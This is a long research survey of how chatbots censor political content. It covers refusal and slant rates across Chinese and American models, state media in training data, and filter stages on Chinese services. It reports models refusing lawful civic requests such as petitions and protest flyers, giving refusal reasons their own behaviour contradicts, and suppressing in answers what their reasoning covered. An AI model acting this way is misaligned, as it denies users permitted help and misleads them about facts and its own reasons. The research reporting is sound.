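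A censored user in China cannot add to such a record and often does not even know about the block. The rules do not require chatbot companies to publish how many blocks they reverse. The CAC announces how many posts its campaigns have removed, but these totals do not include reversals. Even a company that kept an honest count would probably reverse very little, because it risks a penalty for restoring the wrong post and has little to lose by leaving a harmless one deleted. Its R would be close to zero, a minimum that is compatible with almost any number of wrongful removals.

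## What chatbots refuse to say about governments

The author of a deleted post may notice and appeal, but a chatbot's refusal leaves no post to restore and no public record of appeals to count. Researchers therefore put the same political questions to many chatbots and compare the answers. This method measures differences between models fairly well but does not easily explain them, because a Chinese model and an American one differ in their training data, their commercial purpose and the laws they fall under.

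### 145 questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu drew 145 questions from three sources: censored events in Pan's earlier social media studies with King and Roberts, Human Rights Watch's reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government blocked individually before blocking the whole edition in 2015. They tested four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot in 2023, DeepSeek in 2025) and five American ones (two versions of Meta's Llama 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, in shuffled order, first in Chinese and then in English, except for Ernie Bot, which they tested only in Chinese and with fewer conversations at some settings.

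The researchers counted refusals and also "completely inaccurate" answers, which left out the key components of the correct answer. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to mention that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her.

| Model, asked in Chinese | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | about 36% | about 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | between 8% and 22% |
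| ChatGLM | 10% | 8% |
| American models | 0% to 2.8% | 6% to 10% |

The difference in refusals is far too large to be measurement error, but the difference in inaccuracy is less clear. The software that labelled the answers agreed with human judges 83% of the time. BaiChuan and ChatGLM have inaccuracy rates within the range of the American models, and only DeepSeek's is clearly higher. That range excludes Llama 2 because it sometimes answered Chinese questions in English. Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

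The inaccurate answers took three forms. Some disputed the question. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as an activist. Some avoided the subject, such as an answer on internet censorship that omitted the national firewall and said the government managed the internet "in accordance with the law". Others were fabricated, such as one that described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. A user who had never heard of Liu would have no reason to doubt this answer, whereas a refusal would at least show that something was missing.

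Pan and Xu used three comparisons to test explanations other than regulation. Every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but that gap was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. If Chinese-language training data were the whole cause, the Chinese models should have behaved much like the American ones when asked in English. The gap between the two groups also narrowed sharply on 30 less sensitive questions, which excluded dissidents and repression. If the Chinese models were simply weaker, or designed for users with different tastes, they should have done badly on those questions too. Finally, the ChatGLM version in the study, released before China's chatbot rules took effect in August 2023, refused far less often than the three later Chinese models.

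The comparison over time is the weakest of these, because it rests on a single model, and Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its openness. The comparison by topic is also flawed. The software counted phrases such as "I do not know" as refusals, but a model trained on censored text may in fact have less information about a dissident than about a famous leader. Pan and Xu describe their study as observational and cross-sectional, and write that it does not establish that regulation caused the censorship.

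The 60% and 36% also don't reflect ordinary use, because most of the questions concerned subjects that China censors. But some refusals were to ordinary questions. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

### Fewer refusals and more slanted answers

Later tests in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found high refusal rates in newer Chinese models. DeepSeek refused 90% of English requests concerning China and 11% of those concerning foreign countries. The corresponding rates were 85% and 11% for Kimi K2.6, 71% and 13% for Qwen3.8 Max, and 99% and 61% for ByteDance's Doubao. These figures are not comparable with those of Pan and Xu, because the requests were different, but they show that most of these models refuse far more requests about China than about other countries.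 Doubao seems to be cautious about politics in general, and more so about the Chinese government.

Refusals are the easiest form of censorship to count. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them from "soft censorship", in which a model answers but omits or plays down important facts. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately in models that interpret images. It tested seven Chinese models and two foreign ones, in Chinese and English, on 200 images covering ten sensitive topics, including the photograph of a man facing tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each labelled all 21,708 answers. An answer counted as slanted if it advanced the Chinese government's official narrative, for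 example by calling a column of tanks a military parade or a Xinjiang detention centre a vocational school.

Four of the models were successive versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

| Model | Refused | Slanted towards the official narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Qwen refused less often, but that doesn't show it became more open, because refusal counts leave out slanted answers. The kind of keyword search that finds most refusals caught less than 5% of these answers, which contain no apology or other telltale phrase.

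Some of the rise may have less political causes. The typical answer grew from about 200 characters to about 800, which left more room for a slanted phrase, and the models differed in size and, in the case of Qwen3.5, in design. The slant labels are also uncertain. Three human experts who checked 200 answers often disagreed about slant, and the main AI judge found fewer than half of the answers that most of them had marked as slanted. It rarely marked an answer as slanted by mistake, so the true rates are probably higher than the published ones.

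The main judge rated 12.9% of Chinese models' answers as slanted, compared with 4.0% of foreign models' answers. That is a ratio of 3.2, but the second judge's ratings gave a ratio of 1.6, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant after Yang and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Language had a more consistent effect. Every model, including the two foreign ones, slanted more answers when asked in Chinese, and the overall rate rose from 5.9% to 16.0%.

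### Flyers and limericks about ten governments

American models also treat governments unequally. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026. The Board chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that lack such laws or do not enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place it named four targets, including a leader and the government as a whole.

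The Board used seven requests: two for criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three for a yes-or-no opinion, and two for material that justified or depicted violence. It sent each request to each model five times, in English, from an Australian internet address, and obtained 13,524 usable replies.

On average, the models refused 14% of requests to criticize authorities in the permissive places and 34% in the restrictive ones, but refusal rates differed widely between models.

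| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

In the Board's statistical model, which allows for differences between chatbots, countries and targets, the odds of refusal are 8.6 times higher for the restrictive places. The 95% confidence interval is very wide, from 2.75 to 27, because the sample contains only ten countries, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

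Local law does not predict the refusals very well. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every requested flyer against Turkey's president, although Turkey is in the restrictive group. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests for criticism of Taiwanese authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Taiwanese law allows such criticism, and Beijing would be unlikely to object to it. The model may have learned that Taiwan is a sensitive subject without learning whom that sensitivity is meant to protect.

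Some models gave reasons for refusing that their own behaviour contradicted. Claude Sonnet 4 declined all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, sometimes saying that it did not write such material about any political leader, but it fulfilled all five requests for one against Donald Trump and all five for one against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited laws against insulting royalty in almost all its refusals about the Thai and Cambodian monarchs, although the user was in Australia. The Board warns that a model's explanation is not reliable evidence of why it refused.

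Requests for opinions produced a different pattern. The models refused 41% of these for both groups of countries, and more than 90% of the requests involving violence. When they did give an opinion, they were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries than in permissive ones. The model's reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of the 232 answers advising against protest in restrictive countries, compared with 12% of the 145 for permissive countries. A warning that protesters in Saudi Arabia may go to prison is accurate and could be useful to somebody there, but it is much less useful to a demonstrator in Brisbane, who faces no such legal risk.

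The Board switched off the cloud providers' additional safety filters and did not test the companies' own apps. These refusals therefore come from the underlying models, and an ordinary user may get different results. The Board also used only a few requests and says it cannot determine what caused the differences. Meta funds the Board, but the Board reports that Meta had no role in the research, and Meta's Llama model was among those with a large gap. Meta declined to comment on the findings, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond, according to the Fortune article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

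### State media in the training data

Text that the Chinese state controls can reach a California company's models even though China's rules do not bind the company. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traced this route in six linked studies.

They began by looking for state text in CulturaX, a public training dataset from a large crawl of the web. They compared it with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. More than 3.1 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, or 1.64%, shared long passages with these articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching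 documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still include most of the matching text.

Companies do not publish the training data of their commercial models, so the researchers tested what the models had memorised. They gave each model the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media and checked whether it could supply the rest. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as high a rate as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

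In an experiment, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, an open model with little Chinese training data, and trained separate copies further on scripted news, other state-controlled news or general Chinese web text. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the copy trained on the most scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

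This experiment shows that state text can change a model's answers, but not how much it has changed any commercial model. That is because material a model learns last tends to have an outsized effect, and companies train their models on a vast mixture of material and then adjust them extensively.

The researchers therefore looked for the same pattern in commercial models by asking identical questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared unlabelled pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into the same language, and judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time, as expected by chance. When an AI judged the answers instead, the figure was 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The pattern also held for questions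 that real users had asked. These percentages measure how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much, so a slightly warmer phrase counts as much as a denial that China is an autocracy.

The final study covered 37 countries that each contain at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, and countries with a less free press differ in many other ways, including what people dare to write online. The pattern held when Messing (2026), one of the researchers, repeated the work on newer models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers across 38 countries. The newer models also completed state media phrases much more often than the older ones.

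Smaller languages may be more exposed to state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) matched 118 million state media articles against web data and found that the articles made up as much as 17.8% of the web text in Uyghur, the language of a people whom China has detained in large numbers.

None of this shows that a government set out to influence chatbots. The Nature paper calls the influence so far "indirect and unintentional", and *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' article in Good Authority, reports no evidence of past attempts. The researchers expect governments to try. Some observers suspect that Russia already has. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) describes the Moscow-based Pravda network, which published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024 and which some analysts believe was meant to contaminate AI training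 data and chatbot answers.

### The same question in two scripts

Comparing a model's answers in Chinese and English is an imperfect test because translation always changes a question slightly. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) avoided this problem in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* by writing identical Chinese sentences in both Simplified characters, which are mostly used in mainland China, and Traditional characters, which are mostly used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. A model processes the two versions as different text, although a reader would find the same words and grammar in both.

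When the researchers asked ChatGPT about the Uyghurs in Simplified Chinese characters, it described their festivals, music and farming, and mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority. In Traditional characters, it described oppression, mass surveillance and large-scale camps.

To measure the difference over many answers, Ahmed and colleagues trained a classifier on articles from Baidu's censored encyclopaedia and from Chinese Wikipedia. The classifier was also 91% accurate at separating censored from uncensored text in news articles it had not seen, which suggests it had learned more than the house styles of the two encyclopaedias. All seven models, from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, showed a bias on at least one measure. Their answers in Simplified characters were generally more neutral, less opinionated or closer to censored text. The bias shrank but did not disappear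 when the researchers wrote the question in English and asked for a reply in Chinese.

The design rules out translation as the reason the answers differ, but differences of opinion could still explain it. Writers in Taipei and Shanghai would probably disagree about Taiwan even without censorship, and a model trained on both would reproduce the disagreement. Whatever the cause, a Chinese speaker in Toronto who types in Simplified characters gets answers closer to the censored version, although Chinese law does not apply there.

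### Law, training data or general caution

Each of these comparisons holds some things constant and leaves others mixed together.

| Comparison | Held constant | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models | the question | law, training data, market, technical skill |
| One model, two languages or scripts | the developer and its rules | state media, or what each group of writers really thinks |
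| One model, sensitive and harmless topics | the model and language | deliberate limits, or thin data on censored subjects |
| One model, two governments | the model and task | foreign law, danger to the user, press coverage of each country |
| One model, two hosting services | the model | a separate filter, or different settings |

For Chinese models, legal compliance is the best-supported explanation. Chinese law requires such restrictions, and they concentrate on the subjects that the state cares about. Quelle and colleagues asked 17 models to write social media posts making either factually grounded claims critical of China or similar harmless claims. All but one of the Chinese models complied with the critical requests less often, by 55 to 78 percentage points. Thin training data cannot explain this gap, because the requests supplied the facts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for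 Secret Knowledge Elicitation* likewise treats censored Chinese models as systems that state falsehoods about subjects on which they have correct information.

The exception was GLM 5.2, from Z.ai, which also makes the ChatGLM family. In Pan and Xu's study, ChatGLM was the Chinese model that refused least. GLM 5.2 is a much later model, so its result weakens the argument that ChatGLM was more open because it predated the 2023 rules. Companies under the same law may restrict their models to different degrees.

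Training data explains the differences between languages better than the law does. An American developer has no legal reason to make its model friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English, and the Llama experiment shows how this could happen unintentionally. Training data explains the Oversight Board's results less well, since the Board asked every question in English. A model could still have learned from English news reports that people go to prison for insulting the Thai king, and generalised this into a reluctance to help. The Board suggests that weak associations from training data may explain some of the differences, while the more consistent refusals probably come from the later stage when companies teach a model how to behave.

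General caution accounts for part of the refusals everywhere. In the tests by Quelle and colleagues, many of the models were hardest to use for propaganda partly because they declined to write political posts at all, even harmless ones. GPT-5.2's nearly equal refusal rates for permissive and restrictive countries are also consistent with general caution. But evenly applied caution cannot explain a gap like Gemini 3 Pro's, and neither can a single company-wide policy, because Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the same requests. The cause must be some difference between the two models, which only Google could identify.

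Comparing a model's answers on different hosts can show where a refusal happens, though not necessarily why. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned Chinese company, on DeepSeek's own service. The questions covered topics such as revenue growth, but the company's annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Another Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, refused 20 questions on its developer's service, including six about the Japanese games company Nintendo, whose report contained nothing politically sensitive. The same model answered all 20 on a different host, so those refusals came from the developer's service. Researchers who tested only that version would have attributed them to the model.

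## Where Chinese chatbots block and what triggers a refusal

When a chatbot such as DeepSeek declines a question, the user usually cannot tell whether a filter blocked the question, a filter blocked the answer, or the model itself wrote the refusal, because the page can look the same in all three cases. Asking the same model the same question on another host can show that the service affects the response, but not at what stage. To find the stage, Ablove and colleagues recorded the traffic between a browser and five Chinese services.

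Researchers worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to choose 80 potentially sensitive questions, then wrote each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, for 240 versions in all. From 9 to 16 March 2025, a program entered each version five times, in a new conversation each time, on each of Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen, with web search available. The researchers then compared the text on the page with the data the service had sent to the browser. If the data contained an answer but the page showed an error, the service had withdrawn the answer.

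### Input, search and output

Input blocking happens before the chatbot starts to search or answer. Qwen rejects the question with an error code showing that the block occurred at the input stage, while Doubao sends only a stock apology and a suggestion to change the subject.

In the search stage, the service decides whether to search the web and passes any results to the model. Baidu-Chat sometimes stops before it fetches anything. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi sometimes stop after the results arrive but before the answer begins.

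At the output stage, the service sends the answer a few words at a time while a filter checks the text produced so far. If the filter finds something forbidden, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen replace the answer with an error message, while Baidu-Chat cuts the answer off on the page, sometimes after a word or two. Baidu-Chat and Qwen can also leave the answer up and add a warning.

The table gives the number of questions that each service blocked at least once in five attempts.

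| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified (of 80) | Traditional (of 80) | Total (of 240) | Most common stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 | output (79% of its blocks) |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 | output (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 | output (62%) |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 | input (74%) |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 | input (89%) |

These totals overstate how often a person who asks once would be blocked, because a question counts as blocked if even one of five attempts was blocked. Baidu-Chat blocked 78% of the questions at least once but only 504 of 1,200 attempts (42%). The two figures are 49% and 32% for Kimi, and 37% and 19% for DeepSeek.

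All five companies answer to the same regulator, but Baidu-Chat blocked 13 times as many questions as Doubao. The language of the question made much less difference. Chinese search companies also vary in how much they block, which suggests that each firm makes its own guess about what to block.

China's rules for chatbots cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but these blocks also affected users abroad. The researchers ran the main tests from outside the mainland. The input blocks had been just as consistent in tests a few weeks earlier on public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. The researchers did not test from inside mainland China, where filters may be stricter.

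### The same question asked five times

When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question at the input stage, it almost always did so all five times. In both Chinese scripts, all four blocked a question about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 and another about the meaning of "May 35th", a coded way of writing 4 June, the date of the massacre. DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao each blocked exactly the same questions in Simplified and Traditional characters but a largely different set in English, so the companies may maintain separate filters for English. Qwen's filter was sometimes stricter in English, blocking two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty, which Qwen usually answered in Chinese.

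Output blocking was much less predictable. Counting each service separately, the researchers found 349 questions blocked at the output stage at least once, but only 29 blocked there every time. This is probably because an input filter receives identical text on every attempt, whereas a language model words its answer differently each time, and only some versions contain whatever triggers the output filter.

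Kimi's output filter blocked 82 questions 203 times when each was asked five times, or about two and a half times per question. If a filter blocks a question at random half the time, five attempts will produce at least one block 97% of the time and five blocks only 3% of the time. Researchers who ask each question once will therefore record about half of such questions as permitted, while those who ask five times and count any block will record nearly all of them as forbidden. Published blocking rates are comparable only if the researchers asked the same number of times.

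Output filters blocked answers most consistently when a question's answer reliably contains a sensitive name or subject, as with "Who is the leader of China?" Qwen's model wrote a correct answer naming Xi Jinping, and the page replaced it with a content security warning. DeepSeek blocked its answer in at least four of the five attempts in every language. Kimi's input filter blocked the question in Simplified Chinese but let it through in Traditional Chinese.

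The chatbot rules don't forbid naming the president, whom state media mention every day, so these blocks were probably wrong under the law, though they may have been correct under a company's own rule. A firm that fears what its model might say about Xi could block any answer that mentions him, and would lose little by withholding a fact that users can find anywhere in China.

The 80 questions cannot show how often filters wrongly stop ordinary users, because the researchers chose them to trigger censorship. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* gives a rough idea. In its final data, models from eight Chinese developers refused 18 of 23,736 attempts (0.08%) to get answers about company reports. No model from elsewhere refused any. Two of the refusals concerned Ralph Lauren, an American fashion company whose report mentions business disruption from the Hong Kong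 protests. Another concerned PTT, a Thai company, for no apparent reason. Each question came with passages from the report, so a filter could react to an attached document rather than to the user's own words.

If forbidden questions are rare, even a rate of 0.08% could mean that a large share of all blocks are mistakes. The true rate on the developers' own services may be higher, because the study reached some of the models only through intermediaries and left out the 20 refusals by Kimi's own service.

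### Search makes blocking more likely

Some services answered less often when they searched the web. Excluding questions blocked at input, DeepSeek answered 88% of the time when it did not search and 22% when it did. Kimi answered 91% of the time without searching and 67% after searching.

One possible reason is that search brings in material that Chinese censors would remove. Seven of the 33 websites that appeared most often in the results, including Wikipedia and the New York Times, are inaccessible in mainland China. DeepSeek blocked 85% of exchanges in which its search results included a Wikipedia page. But DeepSeek decided when to search, and it may have searched mainly on the most contentious topics, which it would have blocked anyway. Testing each question both with and without search would separate the two explanations.

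### What the reasoning contained and the answer left out

The models sometimes refused to answer even without a filter. Ablove and colleagues counted these refusals separately and listed 57 of them, 36 from DeepSeek. None was consistent across repeated attempts, and the questions that triggered them were refused in an average of three out of five attempts.

Slanted answers varied too. When the researchers asked Qwen in Simplified Chinese why Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, had been dismissed, it called the dismissal a normal rotation of officials in one answer and mentioned reports of an extramarital affair in the other four. The researchers conclude that training a model to avoid subjects is not yet reliable enough to satisfy strict legal requirements, which would explain why the companies add filters. They describe their results as a snapshot, and all five services had changed since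 January 2025.

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, so researchers can examine both. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) compared the two in DeepSeek-R1 for *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, a website that archives articles censored in China, and asked the model in Chinese to comment on each as a social issue in China. They used DeepSeek's own service for developers in February and March 2025.

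For 12 topics (1.9%), the service returned an error or a blank reply. For another 72 (about 11%), the reasoning used the topic's keywords but the answer contained none of them. These cases were most common for topics about law, politics and history, and none involved technology or rural issues.

In these 72 cases the model had evidently processed the subject, so ignorance cannot explain why the answer omitted it. The researchers could not tell whether training or a further filtering step had removed it, because DeepSeek does not disclose what happens between the reasoning and the answer. An answer can also discuss an event without naming it, though the examples the researchers print are plainly off the subject.

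None of the 20 neutral topics in the comparison group, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal, produced a mismatch, but the group is small. If mismatches occurred at random in 11% of cases whatever the subject, 20 topics would still produce none about one time in ten. The stronger evidence is that answers to neutral questions kept a significantly larger share of the reasoning's keywords than answers to sensitive questions did.

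Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated its reply as the answer R1 should have written. R1's actual answers used words such as "oversight", "media" and "participation" less often than V3's replies, and "transparency" was missing from R1's answers on 52 topics where V3 used it. This comparison is weaker because the words most often missing also included "dimension" and "objective", which anyone might use when planning an essay, so V3 may have copied the style of the reasoning. V3 is also censored, so its replies may have left out some of the same facts.

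### The same request in Guangzhou and Lyon

Sensitive questions differ from harmless ones in many ways at once, so a list of blocked questions cannot show which feature caused the block. For *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues wrote requests that differed in one feature at a time. Each came from "an ordinary citizen" who wanted help with something lawful and peaceful concerning one of 18 policies, such as a minimum wage or press registration. The researchers varied three things:

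- the place, which was in China, in a foreign democracy or made up;
- whether the citizen supported or opposed the government's policy;
- whether the citizen wanted to organise other people, for example in a petition or a strike, or to research and write alone.

The combinations produced 216 political requests, and the researchers added 12 non-political ones, such as organising a book drive for a library. Moving a request from Guangzhou and Wuhan to Lyon and Marseille changed only the names of the cities and the government.

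| Place in the request | Refused by Chinese models | Refused by American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Made-up towns | 28.5% | 0.3% |

The four Chinese models (DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 Max) refused about 62 percentage points more often when a request was about China than when it was about somewhere else. Kimi gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but pointed the user to official channels for Chinese cities. Two AI systems labelled the answers. People who labelled a sample of 480 found a slightly smaller gap, with refusal rates of 77.3% for China and 21.6% elsewhere.

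General caution cannot explain the gap, because the task stayed the same. The made-up towns show that naming a place was not enough to cause a refusal. Lack of information is an unlikely cause, since organising a petition in Wuhan takes no more knowledge than organising one in Lyon. But the risk to the user does differ, and a developer might want its model to be more careful with people who could be arrested. Liu and colleagues say their design shows that the place matters but not why, and that it cannot attribute the difference to Chinese regulation.

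*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which an older Qwen model refused a politically sensitive question about China but answered its French counterpart.

### Organising and criticising

Studies of Chinese social media a decade earlier found that human censors mainly removed posts that could lead to collective action and left most criticism alone. The Chinese chatbots partly follow that pattern. They refused 32.6% of requests to write or research alone and 59.7% of requests to organise others, a difference of 27 points. When the citizen supported the government, the refusal rate still rose from 23.6% to 53.7%. Across all the requests, opposing the government raised refusals by 15 points.

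These averages conceal large differences between the four models.

| Model | Increase in refusals when the place is China, not a foreign country | Increase when the request involves organising others |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 79 points | −2 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 74 points | 19 points |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 58 points | 42 points |
| Doubao | 38 points | 49 points |

DeepSeek refused more often when requests were set in China, but not when they involved organising. Doubao refused almost every request about China, whatever the citizen wanted to do, so organising could hardly raise that rate further. Nearly all of the 49-point increase in its refusals for organising must therefore come from requests set in foreign or made-up places. This looks more like a general restriction on helping people organise than specific protection of the Chinese government. Only Qwen and, to a lesser extent, Kimi combined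 the effects of place and organising in the way older research on censors would predict.

The 12 non-political requests were meant to check whether organising is sensitive in itself. Organising a book drive or something similar raised refusals by only 8 points, about 19 points less than organising around politics did. That difference is statistically significant when allowing for variation between topics (p = 0.037) but not between the four models (p = 0.26), so other Chinese models might not show it.

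The chatbots were less tolerant of criticism than the human censors had been. When asked to oppose a government policy without organising anyone, the four models refused 42% of the time. Those requests covered foreign and made-up places as well as China, so the refusal rate for criticism of Chinese policy was probably much higher.

The models could tell criticism from organising. When given the same requests in Chinese and asked only to label them, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen correctly labelled 95% of the requests to write alone as not involving mobilisation. Yet they had refused about a fifth of the requests they labelled this way. Doubao often declined even to label requests about organising in China.

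Liu and colleagues suggest that chatbot companies block broadly because they can be punished for an answer they should have stopped, but gain nothing from the information that criticism gives the government. They also consider two other causes that their data cannot rule out. The effects of safety training aimed at other harms may have spread to politics, or the models may have learned this caution from their training text.

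### Fewer refusals in Chinese

In a Chinese version of the experiment, organising had almost the same effect as in English, but the gap between China and foreign countries fell from 62 points to about 18. This is partly because the models refused outright less often and instead gave hedged or partial help in 22% of the Chinese answers, compared with 2% of the English ones. Counting those answers as failures to help raises the gap in Chinese to 32 points.

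Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, describes a more extreme case. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, refused four of 16 sensitive questions in Chinese. Two Qwen3.5 models from February 2026 refused none, but an AI judge gave their answers 5 out of 5 for following the Communist Party's line. Answers about comparable Western events, such as the shooting of student protesters at Kent State University in 1970, scored about 1, or neutral. This evidence is weak because it rests on 16 questions and one AI judge, and in a related test Frank found that AI judges reported two to three times as much political evasion as human raters did. In the larger test of Qwen's image models, refusals also fell as slanted answers increased.

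### Why the comparison between countries was inconclusive

Liu and colleagues also tested whether Chinese models are stricter than American ones specifically about politics. They used a different set of requests, made up of 58 harmful political ones, on subjects such as rigging an election or planning a coup, and 58 harmful non-political ones of similar severity. Chinese models refused 88.8% of the political requests and American models 64.7%, a gap of 24.1 points. The gap on the non-political requests was 5.7 points (100% against 94.3%), so 18.4 points of the political gap were specific to politics.

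Of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four, about a quarter gave a gap at least as large as the observed one (p = 0.243), so the result was not statistically significant. The gap disappeared without two permissive American models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused about as many of the political requests as the Chinese models did.

This is consistent with the 62-point gap. The comparison between countries covers only eight models, which differ in training data, design and purpose as well as nationality. The place-name experiment compares each model with itself, so those differences cancel out. The harmful requests also came from would-be oppressors. A company might reasonably refuse to help with a coup in any country while still helping citizens to petition, so a high refusal rate on such requests is not evidence of censorship.

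The American models were also more likely to refuse requests that were set in China or involved organising, though both effects were weaker. They refused 22.9% of requests set in China and almost none set elsewhere, a far smaller gap than in the Chinese models. Organising raised their refusal rate from 0.5% to 15%.

Small samples can overstate or understate the gap between a chatbot's refusal rates on Chinese and Western questions. Frank first compared dozens of models on eight questions about China and matching Western ones, then repeated the test with 32 questions of each kind. Kimi-K2's gap fell from 88 points to 9. Baidu's Ernie refused more of the Western questions in the first test, but in the second its refusal rate was 74 points higher on the Chinese ones.

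The models that refused most often when asked directly were not the ones whose refusals held up best under pressure.

### Filter or model

The traffic recordings show where a service stopped an exchange, but not which feature of the request caused it, because the questions had no matched controls. The experiment with place names identifies the cause, but it doesn't show where the refusal happened, because Liu and colleagues counted a block by the platform's filter as a refusal. Together, the two studies establish that Chinese services use separate filters at several stages and that mentioning China strongly affects whether a request is refused. They don't show how much of the 62-point gap comes from the filters and how much from the models.

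In the labelling task, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen received the text of the same requests and did not refuse to label any of them. An input filter that reacted only to the wording should have blocked some of these labelling prompts too, so the refusals probably came from the models, or from output filters reacting to the help the models had begun to write.

A test outside DeepSeek's own service also points to censorship in the model itself. *R1dacted* (2025) took 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek-R1 censored and gave them to DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model from which R1 was partly developed, running on Microsoft's Azure cloud. V3 answered 12.92% of them with stock text favourable to China and refused 0.48%. Microsoft has no evident reason to insert praise of China, so these answers must come from the model. But V3 did not censor most of the prompts, so R1's own training probably added much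 of its censorship.

Doubao's results show how misleading a count from one layer can be. In March 2025 Doubao blocked 14 of 240 questions, the fewest of the five services, but in the 2026 experiment it refused 71 of the 72 requests set in China. The first test used factual questions and the second used requests for help with organising, and the company may also have tightened its rules in between. Sending the paired requests to a live service while recording its traffic would show which layer stopped each one.

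## How a filter's values are set and how they drift

Doubao's low blocking rate in 2025 and high refusal rate in 2026 may partly reflect a change in the chatbot itself. ByteDance may have tightened its rules, trained the model on different text, or replaced the model with a newer one, any of which would change what the chatbot treats as forbidden. Such a change over time is called value drift, whether or not anyone decided on it.

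### Meta's 2025 rule change

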